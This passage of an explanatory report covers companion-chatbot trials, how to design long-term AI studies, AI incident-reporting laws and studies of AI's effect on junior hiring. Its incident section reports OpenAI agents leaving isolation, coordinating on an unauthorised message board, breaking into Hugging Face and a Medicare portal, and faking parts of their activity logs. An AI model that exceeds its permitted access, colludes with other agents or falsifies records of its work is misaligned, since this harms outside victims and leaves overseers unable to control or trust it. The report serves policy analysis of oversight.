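The link between heavier use and loneliness is only a correlation, even though it comes from a randomized trial. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot people used but not how much they used it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of chatbot use made people lonelier on average.

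*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial that varied the chatbot's friendliness much more precisely. The researchers worked at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. They made five versions of one open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. They did this with a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to change its behaviour. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

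In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. Yet people with the friendly versions reported about 6 points more sadness on average when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between liking something and wanting it. A single-session study would have shown the 11-point gap but missed the later changes, which matters because companies often train models on people's reactions to short conversations.

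The trial supports the claim that friendlier versions caused more attachment, although moderately friendly ones increased it most. The evidence that attachment deepened steadily is weaker. Sadness at the end of conversations rose for all versions, but mainly in the final week of the study, when people may have been reacting to the coming loss of daily access.

Four weeks of conversations with the AI brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological and social health. The comparison group was 1,506 other people from the same pool, who talked to the AI once and returned a month later. They may have used AI during that month. A third of participants in the main trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the year before it began, mostly through general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

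People who depend on a companion chatbot may react much more strongly to losing it than other users do. TechWorld BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* describes the AI Security Institute's analysis of an online community of more than two million people interested in AI companions. When chatbots went down, some users reported anxiety, disrupted sleep and neglected responsibilities. People who barely notice an outage have little reason to post about it, so these accounts can't show how common such reactions are.

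### People who leave and models that change

Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people, but only 39% finished. Dropout this high can make a chatbot appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose 50 people are lonely and score 3 on a loneliness scale, while another 50 score 1, so the average is 2. If 30 of the lonely people leave and nobody's score changes, the average for those who remain is about 1.6, and the chatbot appears to have reduced loneliness.

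Comparing each person's last score with their first would avoid this mistake. But it wouldn't help if people left because they were getting worse, since nobody would record the decline. Randomization doesn't solve the problem either, because different versions of a chatbot may drive away different kinds of people. If a cold chatbot bores lonely people and a warm one annoys sociable people, the people remaining in the two groups will no longer be comparable.

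Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of their 2,028 participants for four weeks. That is very good, but losing 11% every month for three years would leave about 30 people. Dropout usually slows after the first few weeks, so a three-year study would probably keep more. It would still need to budget for keeping in touch with people who move, change schools or lose interest, and for finding out why people left.

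The AI will also change over several years. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by running their own fixed model, which is practical for a month but would make a long study less relevant. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how strongly each seeks a relationship with the user, and the average rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. If that continued, a model kept fixed for three years would score almost three points lower than newer ones.

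If researchers let the model change during a study, they need to know when. Suppose users' dependence on a chatbot rises sharply in the seventh month, just after the company makes it warmer. With a log of model versions, researchers could see that the rise followed the update, but not whether the update caused it, because everyone received it at once. Companies often release updates gradually. If they chose at random who got an update first, researchers could compare people who had the new version with those still waiting for it.

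### What a study of several years would need

Existing records cover long periods or many people, but they rarely measure learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares the available datasets and finds that companies' usage records have millions of observations but no learning outcomes. The experiments it covers measure learning but have at most about a thousand participants. One of the two exceptions to this pattern uses an adaptive-learning platform, an online system that adjusts lessons to each student. Such platforms can log every step a student takes and estimate which skills the student has mastered, so a long study could build on existing measurements.

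*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) shows why everyone in such a study needs to take a test without AI. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and looks for changes in practice style that it associates with AI. Codeforces doesn't enforce any restriction on AI, but some of its users also compete in the ICPC, a university contest that bans it. Among users with no link to elite contests, those with a stronger AI-associated practice pattern improved more slowly. Among newer users who reached the ICPC, those who shifted more towards that pattern had better results without AI.

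A likely explanation is that programmers have to be good to qualify for the contest, so it included people who had used AI to practise better but not those who had used it to avoid practice. Anyone who looked only at the contest results might conclude that AI helps programmers learn. The study is observational, so it can't establish this explanation, but a test of all users would at least include the people whom AI had held back.

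Tests of people's skills without AI would have to be supervised, since a quarter or more of the people told not to use AI in Shen and Tamkin's early pilots used it anyway. The tests should stay equally difficult from year to year without repeating questions people might remember. Regular testing could help maintain people's skills, so researchers might test a random subset of participants only at the beginning and the end. Questions about loneliness or dependence need the same wording throughout the study.

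The hardest requirement to meet is a fair comparison group. Few people would agree to avoid AI for years, and METR struggled to find programmers willing to avoid it for even half their tasks. *Staggered access*, which the electronics manufacturer used for Copilot, is less demanding because people only have to wait for access. For example, an education authority could introduce an AI tutor in 60 schools over three years, 20 at a time and in random order. Every pupil would take a mathematics test without AI each summer. The table shows how many years of access pupils would have had by each test.

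| Schools | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Next 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Last 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second test can show the effect of two years with the tutor, by comparing the first 20 schools with the last 20. By the third test, the last schools have also had the tutor for a year, so the comparison can show only the effect of two additional years. To measure the full effect of three years, the authority would have to make the last schools wait another year.

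Pupils in the waiting schools would also have chatbots at home, so the comparison would measure the effect of adding the school's tutor to the AI pupils already use, not the overall effect of AI on their mathematics.

If no one is willing to wait for access to AI, researchers could give it to everyone and randomize how it helps, as Bastani and colleagues did with their two GPT-4 groups. One group might get complete answers on request, while the other might have to attempt each problem first. The result would help designers of such tools, but it wouldn't show how either group compares with pupils working without AI. A trial that varies only the model has the same limitation.

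Researchers would also have to decide in advance what results would make them stop the study early. If pupils with the tutor scored 17% lower after the first year, it would be hard to justify giving it to the next 20 schools just to complete the study.

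## Reports of incidents

Some harm from AI happens suddenly, often to people who aren't in any study, so researchers learn about it mainly from reports of individual events. An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, though definitions vary across databases and laws. One good report can prove that a kind of failure is possible and help explain it, but working out how common the failure is takes much more evidence.

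### How an incident becomes a record

Most public records of AI incidents are based on news stories. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, collects news stories and other public accounts, and its editors group those about the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and sort news stories. Stein and colleagues note that databases built from public sources have already helped people classify and quantify AI's harms. Such databases can be built without companies' cooperation, but they miss incidents that never become public. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners at NIST's workshops repeatedly asked for better guidance on monitoring incidents.

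Companies can fill some of the gaps by disclosing failures that only they can see, but they also choose what to leave out. In early September 2026, outside researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an abandoned German wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned (unintended) behaviour.

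A law can require reports from companies that would otherwise stay silent. How much it adds depends on which events it covers.

### What the law counts

Suppose a self-driving car stops a few centimetres from a cyclist. The AI Incident Database would accept this as an incident, because its definition includes near-harm. The OECD would call it a *hazard*, an event that could plausibly have led to an incident. Under the EU's AI Act it would not be a "serious incident" unless it caused serious harm of some other kind. Because these definitions differ, totals from the three sources are not directly comparable.

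California's law on the most capable AI models, SB 53, is narrower still. It recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage.
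- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the deception.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
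|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Makers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| What they must report | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
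| To whom | National authorities for high-risk systems; the EU's AI Office for general-purpose models | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How fast | High-risk systems: 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of infrastructure. General-purpose models: "without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
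| When the duty starts | August 2025 for general-purpose models; December 2027 or August 2028 for high-risk systems, after a postponement | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The public will see little of what companies report. California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. The EU's *AI Act* doesn't require authorities to publish the reports they receive.

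California therefore has no published count of incidents under the law yet. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it isn't clear companies are complying, according to the local news site Mission Local. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, but few would know what happens inside an AI company.

### The breach at Hugging Face

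The first large test of these arrangements came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be working in isolation on an evaluation of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
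| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and used the internet without permission during training | One team at OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage | OpenAI's incident managers, who didn't know how significant the messages were |
| 11 July | Agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | The public, but not whose agent it was |
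| 19 July | A security alert prompted an investigation at OpenAI | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face and announced its involvement | The public |

The delay between 16 and 21 July was short compared with the six weeks between late May and early July. Someone at OpenAI had seen the warning signs, but the people who later had to respond didn't understand their importance. After the outage, OpenAI made repairs and resumed its tests. An internal reporting system that combined the two sets of facts might have prevented the breach.

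On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research published their own analysis. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. No benchmark was designed to detect cooperation on this scale between agents meant to work separately. A study of customers would not have found it either, because the main model involved was never intended for release.

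According to OpenAI's account, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in the hacking test, yet those tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents may have spent longer on unsolved tasks and so had more time to post. Still, the finding suggests that evaluators should give models an acceptable way to give up.

The outside investigation was narrow in scope. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and METR (2026) says they took no payment. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the full scope as 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the warning signs in May. The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated the incident or fixed the problems. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did that week,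 but the public still depends on OpenAI for an account of what its staff knew beforehand.

METR wants future investigations to go further and establish, for example, whether particular training caused the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that such investigations could take weeks or months, and that narrower inquiries could provide basic facts sooner.

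SB 53 played no part in this. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or suffered physical injury, so only the deception category could have applied. Arnold and Llerena had argued in July that the breach might fall outside that category too, partly because it was hard to show that the breach demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe. They also noted that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

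The investigation later found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This evidence became public 16 days after the official gave the state's view. It is relevant to one of the law's conditions but doesn't prove that the breach met all of them. Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that a company may need a full investigation to find out whether it has to report, even though reporting is meant to get incidents investigated.

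### The Medicare portal

An earlier incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public files behind a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, didn't notice.

OpenAI found the intrusion only because the breach at Hugging Face led it to search older records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released by the Australian government, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after recording it. The company later said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its preliminary findings sooner,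 according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which also received hoaxes and was checked by staff once a day. They read it on 11 September and confirmed the weakness on 15 September, when they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, and took the site offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nothing until 19 September. Ministers weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public two days later.

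OpenAI had published its promised framework on 16 September, with six reports of misaligned behaviour that didn't include the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that cases affecting outsiders go on a "Slow Track", although OpenAI says it will publish an initial notice as soon as possible. There are good reasons to delay publishing the details until the victim has fixed the weakness, but they don't justify waiting to tell the victim, who can't fix it without knowing about it.

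The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Australian ministers described the impact as minor. Under Arnold and Llerena's reading of SB 53, California would probably not require a report of an incident like this. The incident was still a useful warning, because the agent was doing a routine research task and nobody had asked it to attack anything.

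Press coverage of the case also shows how errors can enter a database. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the intrusion to 18 July, which would place it after the breach at Hugging Face. The intrusion actually came about three weeks earlier.

### Why counts are not rates

Incident databases don't have a *denominator*, such as the number of times people used AI, so researchers can't calculate a rate of incidents from them alone. A database might list twice as many incidents this year as last year because people used AI more, not because AI became more dangerous.

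In a hypothetical example, a chatbot's users report 100 incidents in one year and 200 in the next, while use grows from one million conversations a year to five million. Reports per million conversations fall 60%, from 100 to 40.

Even that comparison works only if people report the same share of incidents in both years. The table shows two ways the share might change.

| | First year | Second year |
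|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 million | 5 million |
| Reports | 100 | 200 |
| Reports per million conversations | 100 | 40 |
| **If people grow tired of reporting:** share of incidents reported | 50% | 20% |
| Actual incidents per million conversations | 200 | 200 |
| **If reporting becomes easier:** share of incidents reported | 20% | 50% |
| Actual incidents per million conversations | 500 | 80 |

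In the first case the chatbot is as dangerous as before, and in the second its incident rate has fallen by 84%. The reports and usage figures are identical in both cases, so they can't show which is true.

The share of incidents that people discover can change quickly. After the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI searched billions of past training and test runs and found the Medicare case, among other results. A chart of known incidents by date of discovery would show a sharp rise in the late summer of 2026, partly because OpenAI had started looking. A company that never searched its records would appear safer.

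Researchers also have to decide what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as 700, one for each agent that decided to join it. Bot Mutiny says that OpenAI's model reached four Australian government systems, but Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports the deputy prime minister's statement that the agent's contact with three of them appeared entirely normal. The total for Australia is either one or four, depending on whether contact that appeared normal counts.

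Incidents per conversation is a reasonable measure for a chatbot, but an agent can work for days on a single request, so incidents per hour of agent activity would be fairer. Companies could calculate this rate from their usage data. A regulator could compare companies only if they all defined incidents and hours in the same way and searched for incidents equally hard. Checking a random sample of records by the same method each year would give a better estimate of the rate than any number of voluntary reports.

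### The case for and against compulsory reports

Compulsory reporting would make the record more complete. Stein and colleagues warn that voluntary arrangements depend on goodwill, so the government hears most from a self-selected group of companies. Arnold and Llerena add that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that says nothing. Requiring every company to report would remove some of that disadvantage and let a regulator warn other companies about a problem that one had found. Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations.

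Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that by requiring companies to disclose evidence, laws such as SB 53 let governments learn before deciding on stricter rules. Governments that regulate too early may lock in rules that don't work, but serious harm may occur while they wait for better evidence. The paper's argument depends on the law collecting useful evidence, and SB 53 missed the most informative incident of its first year.

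Requiring reports of more kinds of incident, the obvious remedy, risks burying the serious ones. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. In the Australian case, an important message arrived in an inbox among hoaxes. If a new law multiplied reports without adding staff to read them, a warning could take just as long to reach someone who can act on it.

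Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report more events in less detail. A company would send a short notice immediately and a full account once it had dealt with the problem, or when officials asked for one. Less urgent events could go into regular summaries. Regulators could also adjust the list of reportable events, because a failure that was surprising at first becomes less informative after many reports. These proposals are sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether they would produce a manageable number of reports.

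Legal risk is harder to deal with. Albanese said that Australia's inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, and California's attorney general is investigating the attack on Hugging Face. An employee who expects a report to become evidence in court has a reason to write as little as possible. A company may also decide not to search old records, because it can't be obliged to report what it hasn't found. Similarly, Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to skip risk assessments or do them badly if only a completed assessment triggers a report. They recommend minimum requirements for how companies assess risks.

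Promising companies secrecy would make them more willing to report incidents, and some secrecy is necessary because a detailed account of a weakness could help an attacker. But secrecy also stops outsiders from checking what a company reports. Stein and colleagues note that full confidentiality in other industries has sometimes created conflicts between commercial interests and public safety. Arnold and Llerena write that in the Hugging Face case, public discussion by outside experts identified many of the questions investigators needed to answer. A reasonable compromise would be to keep technical details confidential for a limited time and publish the basic facts, including what happened, who was affected and how long the company took to tell them.

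*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the state to extend SB 53, including to the monitoring of models during training and testing. That would cover the stage at which the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents happened. It would also impose the same costs on OpenAI's competitors, so the company's support isn't purely a concession.

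### What AI can borrow from aviation

*California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, describes a proposal for a public registry of AI incidents, similar to the registries in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Aviation also has a separate, confidential system for near misses. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report a mistake to NASA, which runs the system for the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names before adding a report to its database. If the person broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the regulator will usually waive the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, which have their own reporting rules.

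The main benefit is that people describe mistakes nobody else would have discovered. A pilot who misreads a confusing chart and lands safely can warn others before someone crashes. Because the reports are voluntary, NASA cautions against using them to estimate how often such mistakes happen, and the same caution applies to reports of AI incidents.

A similar system would have suited the events of late May, when agents had broken rules inside OpenAI but hadn't yet attacked Hugging Face. An employee could have reported the unauthorised messages to a neutral body without waiting for managers to decide whether they mattered. Other companies could then have checked their own agents for the same behaviour. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, which has many thousands of pilots, because only a handful of companies have models this capable. Readers could often guess which company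 a report came from, so the body might have to combine several reports or delay publication.

Confidential reporting would not have suited the Medicare case once OpenAI knew about it, because Services Australia needed to know immediately that someone had entered its system. An anonymous summary in a database would not have helped. Incidents that affect outsiders need separate handling, with a direct and prompt warning to the victim, much as aviation treats accidents separately from near misses.

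Near-miss reporting also relies on someone noticing the near miss. A pilot usually knows when she has come too close to another aircraft, but the agent's visit to the Medicare site was in OpenAI's records for almost two months before anyone there identified it. A confidential reporting system for AI would therefore work only if companies also searched their records regularly.

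## Attributing changes in employment and public life to AI

Researchers have to use statistics to estimate AI's share of a fall in hiring, because the fall comes from thousands of employers' decisions and no record shows which decisions would have been different without AI. An incident report, by contrast, describes a single event, which investigators can usually trace to a particular AI system.

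The date when a trend begins is weak evidence of its cause. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and since then the number of young Americans in jobs that AI can partly do has fallen. But the US central bank also raised interest rates sharply in 2022, technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and many office workers kept working partly from home. Any of these could have led employers to hire fewer beginners.

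### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares occupations instead of relying on dates alone. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

Their method depends on *exposure*, a score for how much of an occupation's work a language model could help with or take over. Software developers score high and electricians score low. The researchers sort occupations into five groups by exposure and track employment in each. The score describes what AI could do, so an occupation can count as highly exposed even if few people in it use AI.

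Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have reached 110% of their starting level, but they were at 89%:

89 ÷ 110 = 0.81, which is 19% lower

On the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the paper gave 13% and then 16%, but those figures came from a different calculation, so they aren't comparable with the 19%.

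The researchers found no comparable gap among older workers in the exposed occupations. This suggests the occupations were not simply in decline, which should have affected older workers too. The gap among young workers came mainly from employers hiring fewer of them, since the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell.

Total employment shows little of this change, partly because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. It grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% overall. Unemployment figures can also miss the change because, as *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) points out, a young person who never gets hired as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer.

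Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's usage data to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks to Claude from those in which they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in the occupations where people most often handed tasks over, but not in those where they most often worked with Claude. This is evidence that AI contributed to the fall, because higher interest rates wouldn't obviously produce the same pattern. But Claude's users may not be typical of their occupations, and the results for occupations where people mostly work with Claude were less clear in later data.

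The researchers say their results are descriptive and don't estimate AI's causal effect. One reason is that employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Another is that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which has a higher share of large firms and exposed jobs than the US economy as a whole.

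They also tested whether other differences between occupations could explain the gap. The table compares the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for people aged 22 to 25 at firms with records going back to 2018. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Difference in employment growth (percentage points, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|
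| Nothing | −17.9 (−25.0 to −10.8) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (−25.8 to −9.8) |
| Remote work | −15.2 (−24.2 to −6.2) |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (−19.5 to +1.3) |
| All three | −8.0 (−19.2 to +3.2) |

Adjusting for education halves the estimate. This may be because graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the unadjusted figure overstates AI's effect. Or AI may mainly affect work that requires a degree, in which case the adjustment removes part of that effect. The researchers found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which is evidence against the first explanation but doesn't rule it out.

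### Remote work and the problem of timing

Some of the decline in junior hiring came too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), that the decline started about six months before ChatGPT's release. According to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*, recent graduates' unemployment was already higher than other workers' in early 2021, and the gap grew from then on. AI could still have made the decline worse.

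Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that hiring of early-career workers fell suddenly at about the time of ChatGPT's release, compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries. It estimates that interest rate changes may account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment. In September 2023, ten months after the release, only 3.7% of US firms told the Census Bureau they were using AI. If AI caused an immediate drop, employers must have been reacting largely to what they expected it to do, or staff must have been using it without their employers' knowledge.

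Lambert and Schindler argue in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that remote work explains the decline better. New employees learn by watching colleagues and asking them questions, and managers find it harder to supervise people they rarely see. A firm whose staff work from home may therefore prefer to hire someone who already knows the job.

Remote work and AI affect mostly the same occupations. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for exposure to both, while electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.77. A study that considers only AI could easily attribute the effects of remote work to AI.

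Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They used difference-in-differences to compare how hiring changed in occupations with more and less exposure to AI and remote work. When they analysed the two separately, greater exposure to either was associated with a fall in the share of new hires who were junior. By 2025, this share had fallen about five percentage points more in occupations one standard deviation above average exposure than in those one standard deviation below. When they analysed both together, the link with remote work remained, while the link with AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

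Brynjolfsson and colleagues later adjusted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, and most of their gap remained. Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires in four countries up to 2025, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted young employees at US firms up to mid-2026. Estimates that try to separate the effects of AI and remote work are also fragile, because occupations' exposure to one is closely correlated with their exposure to the other. If 90 of 100 occupations rank high on both or low on both, the result depends mainly on the other ten, and a small change in the data or the rankings can change which factor appears responsible.

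Other research also points to remote work. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler cite an estimate by Emanuel and colleagues that remote work can account for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since 2019.

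The largest shift to remote work came in 2020, so remote work doesn't easily explain why the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured was still widening in 2026. But employers may have taken years to notice that beginners learned less at home. It is also quite possible that remote work started the decline and AI later added to it.

All these comparisons use an occupation's exposure to AI as a substitute for actual use. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) instead links surveys of AI use in Denmark to government records of pay and working hours. Lambert and Schindler report that the Danish study found little effect on either two years after ChatGPT's release. But early adopters may differ from other workers and employers, and average pay and hours for people in work can stay the same while employers hire fewer beginners.

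### Contract reviews as a natural experiment

To separate AI's effects from those of everything else that changed after 2022, researchers need firms that adopted AI for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) identifies such a reason in how large companies buy software.

The study covers 5,414 multinational firms that were already paying for GitHub's service for storing and managing code. The firms employ 45 million people, including 38% of US programmers. In January 2023 GitHub began selling them a business version of Copilot. At such firms, lawyers, security experts and purchasing managers have to approve a new tool before staff can install it. Getting all these people to consider one product takes effort, but they already meet GitHub's sales staff at regular contract reviews.

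Raymond and Dillon used the review dates on record in December 2022, before the business version of Copilot went on sale. A firm with a review in February 2023 had an easy opportunity to buy Copilot nine months before a firm with a review in November, although neither had chosen its date with Copilot in mind. They combined GitHub's sales records with Revelio Labs data on hiring and departures, which comes mainly from LinkedIn profiles.

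Simpler comparisons using the same data give contradictory results. After November 2022, firms that eventually bought Copilot cut their hiring of technical staff by about 10% relative to firms that didn't, which suggests that AI reduces employment. But their technical workforce, relative to that of the other firms, was about 7% larger than before, which suggests the opposite. Both results are probably misleading, because the firms that bought Copilot had expanded rapidly in 2021 and would have had more staff and a steeper slowdown in hiring even without it.

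The review date serves as an *instrumental variable*, meaning that it changes who gets a treatment and can't affect the outcome in any other way. Cui and colleagues used a random offer of Copilot in the same way. The calculation here has three steps.

1. *Measure the effect of reviews on adoption.* Four quarters after a review, the share of firms that had bought Copilot was 21.5 percentage points higher than it would have been without the review, judging by firms still waiting for theirs.
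2. *Measure the effect of reviews on hiring.* Over the same period, quarterly hiring of technical staff fell by 0.073 on a logarithmic scale, or about 7%, relative to firms still waiting.
3. *Divide the effect on hiring by the effect on adoption.* As with the random offer, the whole effect must come from those it led to use Copilot, here 21.5% of firms.

−0.073 ÷ 0.215 = −0.340

e^(−0.340) = 0.71, or a fall of 29%

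The second line converts the logarithm back into a percentage. The result applies only to firms that bought Copilot because a review made buying it easier, not to firms that would have bought it anyway or that still didn't want it after their review.

The paper's introduction also gives a 7.6% fall in hiring and a 20-point rise in adoption, but these figures come from a separate analysis of monthly data. Dividing the monthly figures in the same way (−0.079 ÷ 0.193) gives a fall of 34%, not 29%.

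The 29% estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%, so it is consistent with no effect, which the paper's abstract omits. The monthly effect of the review itself is clearer, though its interval, from a fall of about 14% to a fall of 0.5%, only just excludes zero.

Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in the number of technical staff after a year, which is consistent with a fall in hiring. The average firm had 823 technical staff and hired about 18 a month, so hiring 7.6% fewer would leave it with about 16 fewer people after a year, or 2% of the total. The estimated change in staff was close to that, at −1.6%, but too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also found no significant rise in departures.

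### Which jobs the firms stopped filling

The fall in hiring was mainly in junior jobs that consist largely of writing code. To identify these, Raymond and Dillon used a language model to estimate how much of each job was coding, based on descriptions of jobs that began before Copilot's launch. The average was 47% for software engineers and 5% for design engineers, who mostly work on physical products. The researchers then divided eight technical roles into the four with the most coding and the four with the least.

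Four quarters after a review, junior hiring in roles with more coding had fallen by about 16% relative to junior hiring in other roles (interval 7% to 25%). This is the firmest result in the study, and a general hiring freeze can't easily explain it. Among firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, the estimated fall for junior software engineers was about 40%, though its interval just includes zero. The researchers detected no fall for experienced software engineers.

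The estimates imply that adopting Copilot cut the share of junior technical recruits starting in the more coding-intensive roles from 72% to 52%. Newly hired experienced engineers also had held their first degree about 1.3 years longer, and more of them had a postgraduate degree.

Less experienced developers gained the most from Copilot in the company trials that Cui and colleagues analysed, but a tool that makes beginners faster may help experienced engineers even more with the tasks they used to give to beginners. An engineer who can get a routine function from Copilot in a minute has less reason to ask for a junior colleague. Raymond and Dillon can't tell whether this happened, because they observed who was hired but not how teams divided their work.

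### What the estimate depends on

Dividing one effect by the other gives the effect of Copilot only if several assumptions hold. One is that firms with early and late reviews were following the same trends before Copilot arrived. The two groups had similar hiring rates and mixes of staff, but firms in the early group were larger because GitHub's sales teams had approached the biggest customers early in the year. Adjusting for size and industry barely changed the results.

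Firms must also not have changed their behaviour in anticipation of a review. There is little sign that they did, since about 4% of the remaining firms bought Copilot each month until the month of their review, when the rate jumped. The review must also not have led any firm to buy Copilot later than it otherwise would have. That is plausible, since a review makes buying easier, but nobody can check it for every firm.

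The assumption most open to doubt is that reviews affected hiring only through Copilot. If firms set their budgets at about the same time as their GitHub reviews, the budgets might explain the fall. Raymond and Dillon tested this by looking at reviews before Copilot's launch and found that those reviews had no effect on technical hiring. However, that test followed firms for only two quarters, and the fall after the launch appeared mainly in the third and fourth. Another check is that hiring of accountants didn't fall after the later reviews, though it probably would have if whole companies had been cutting back.

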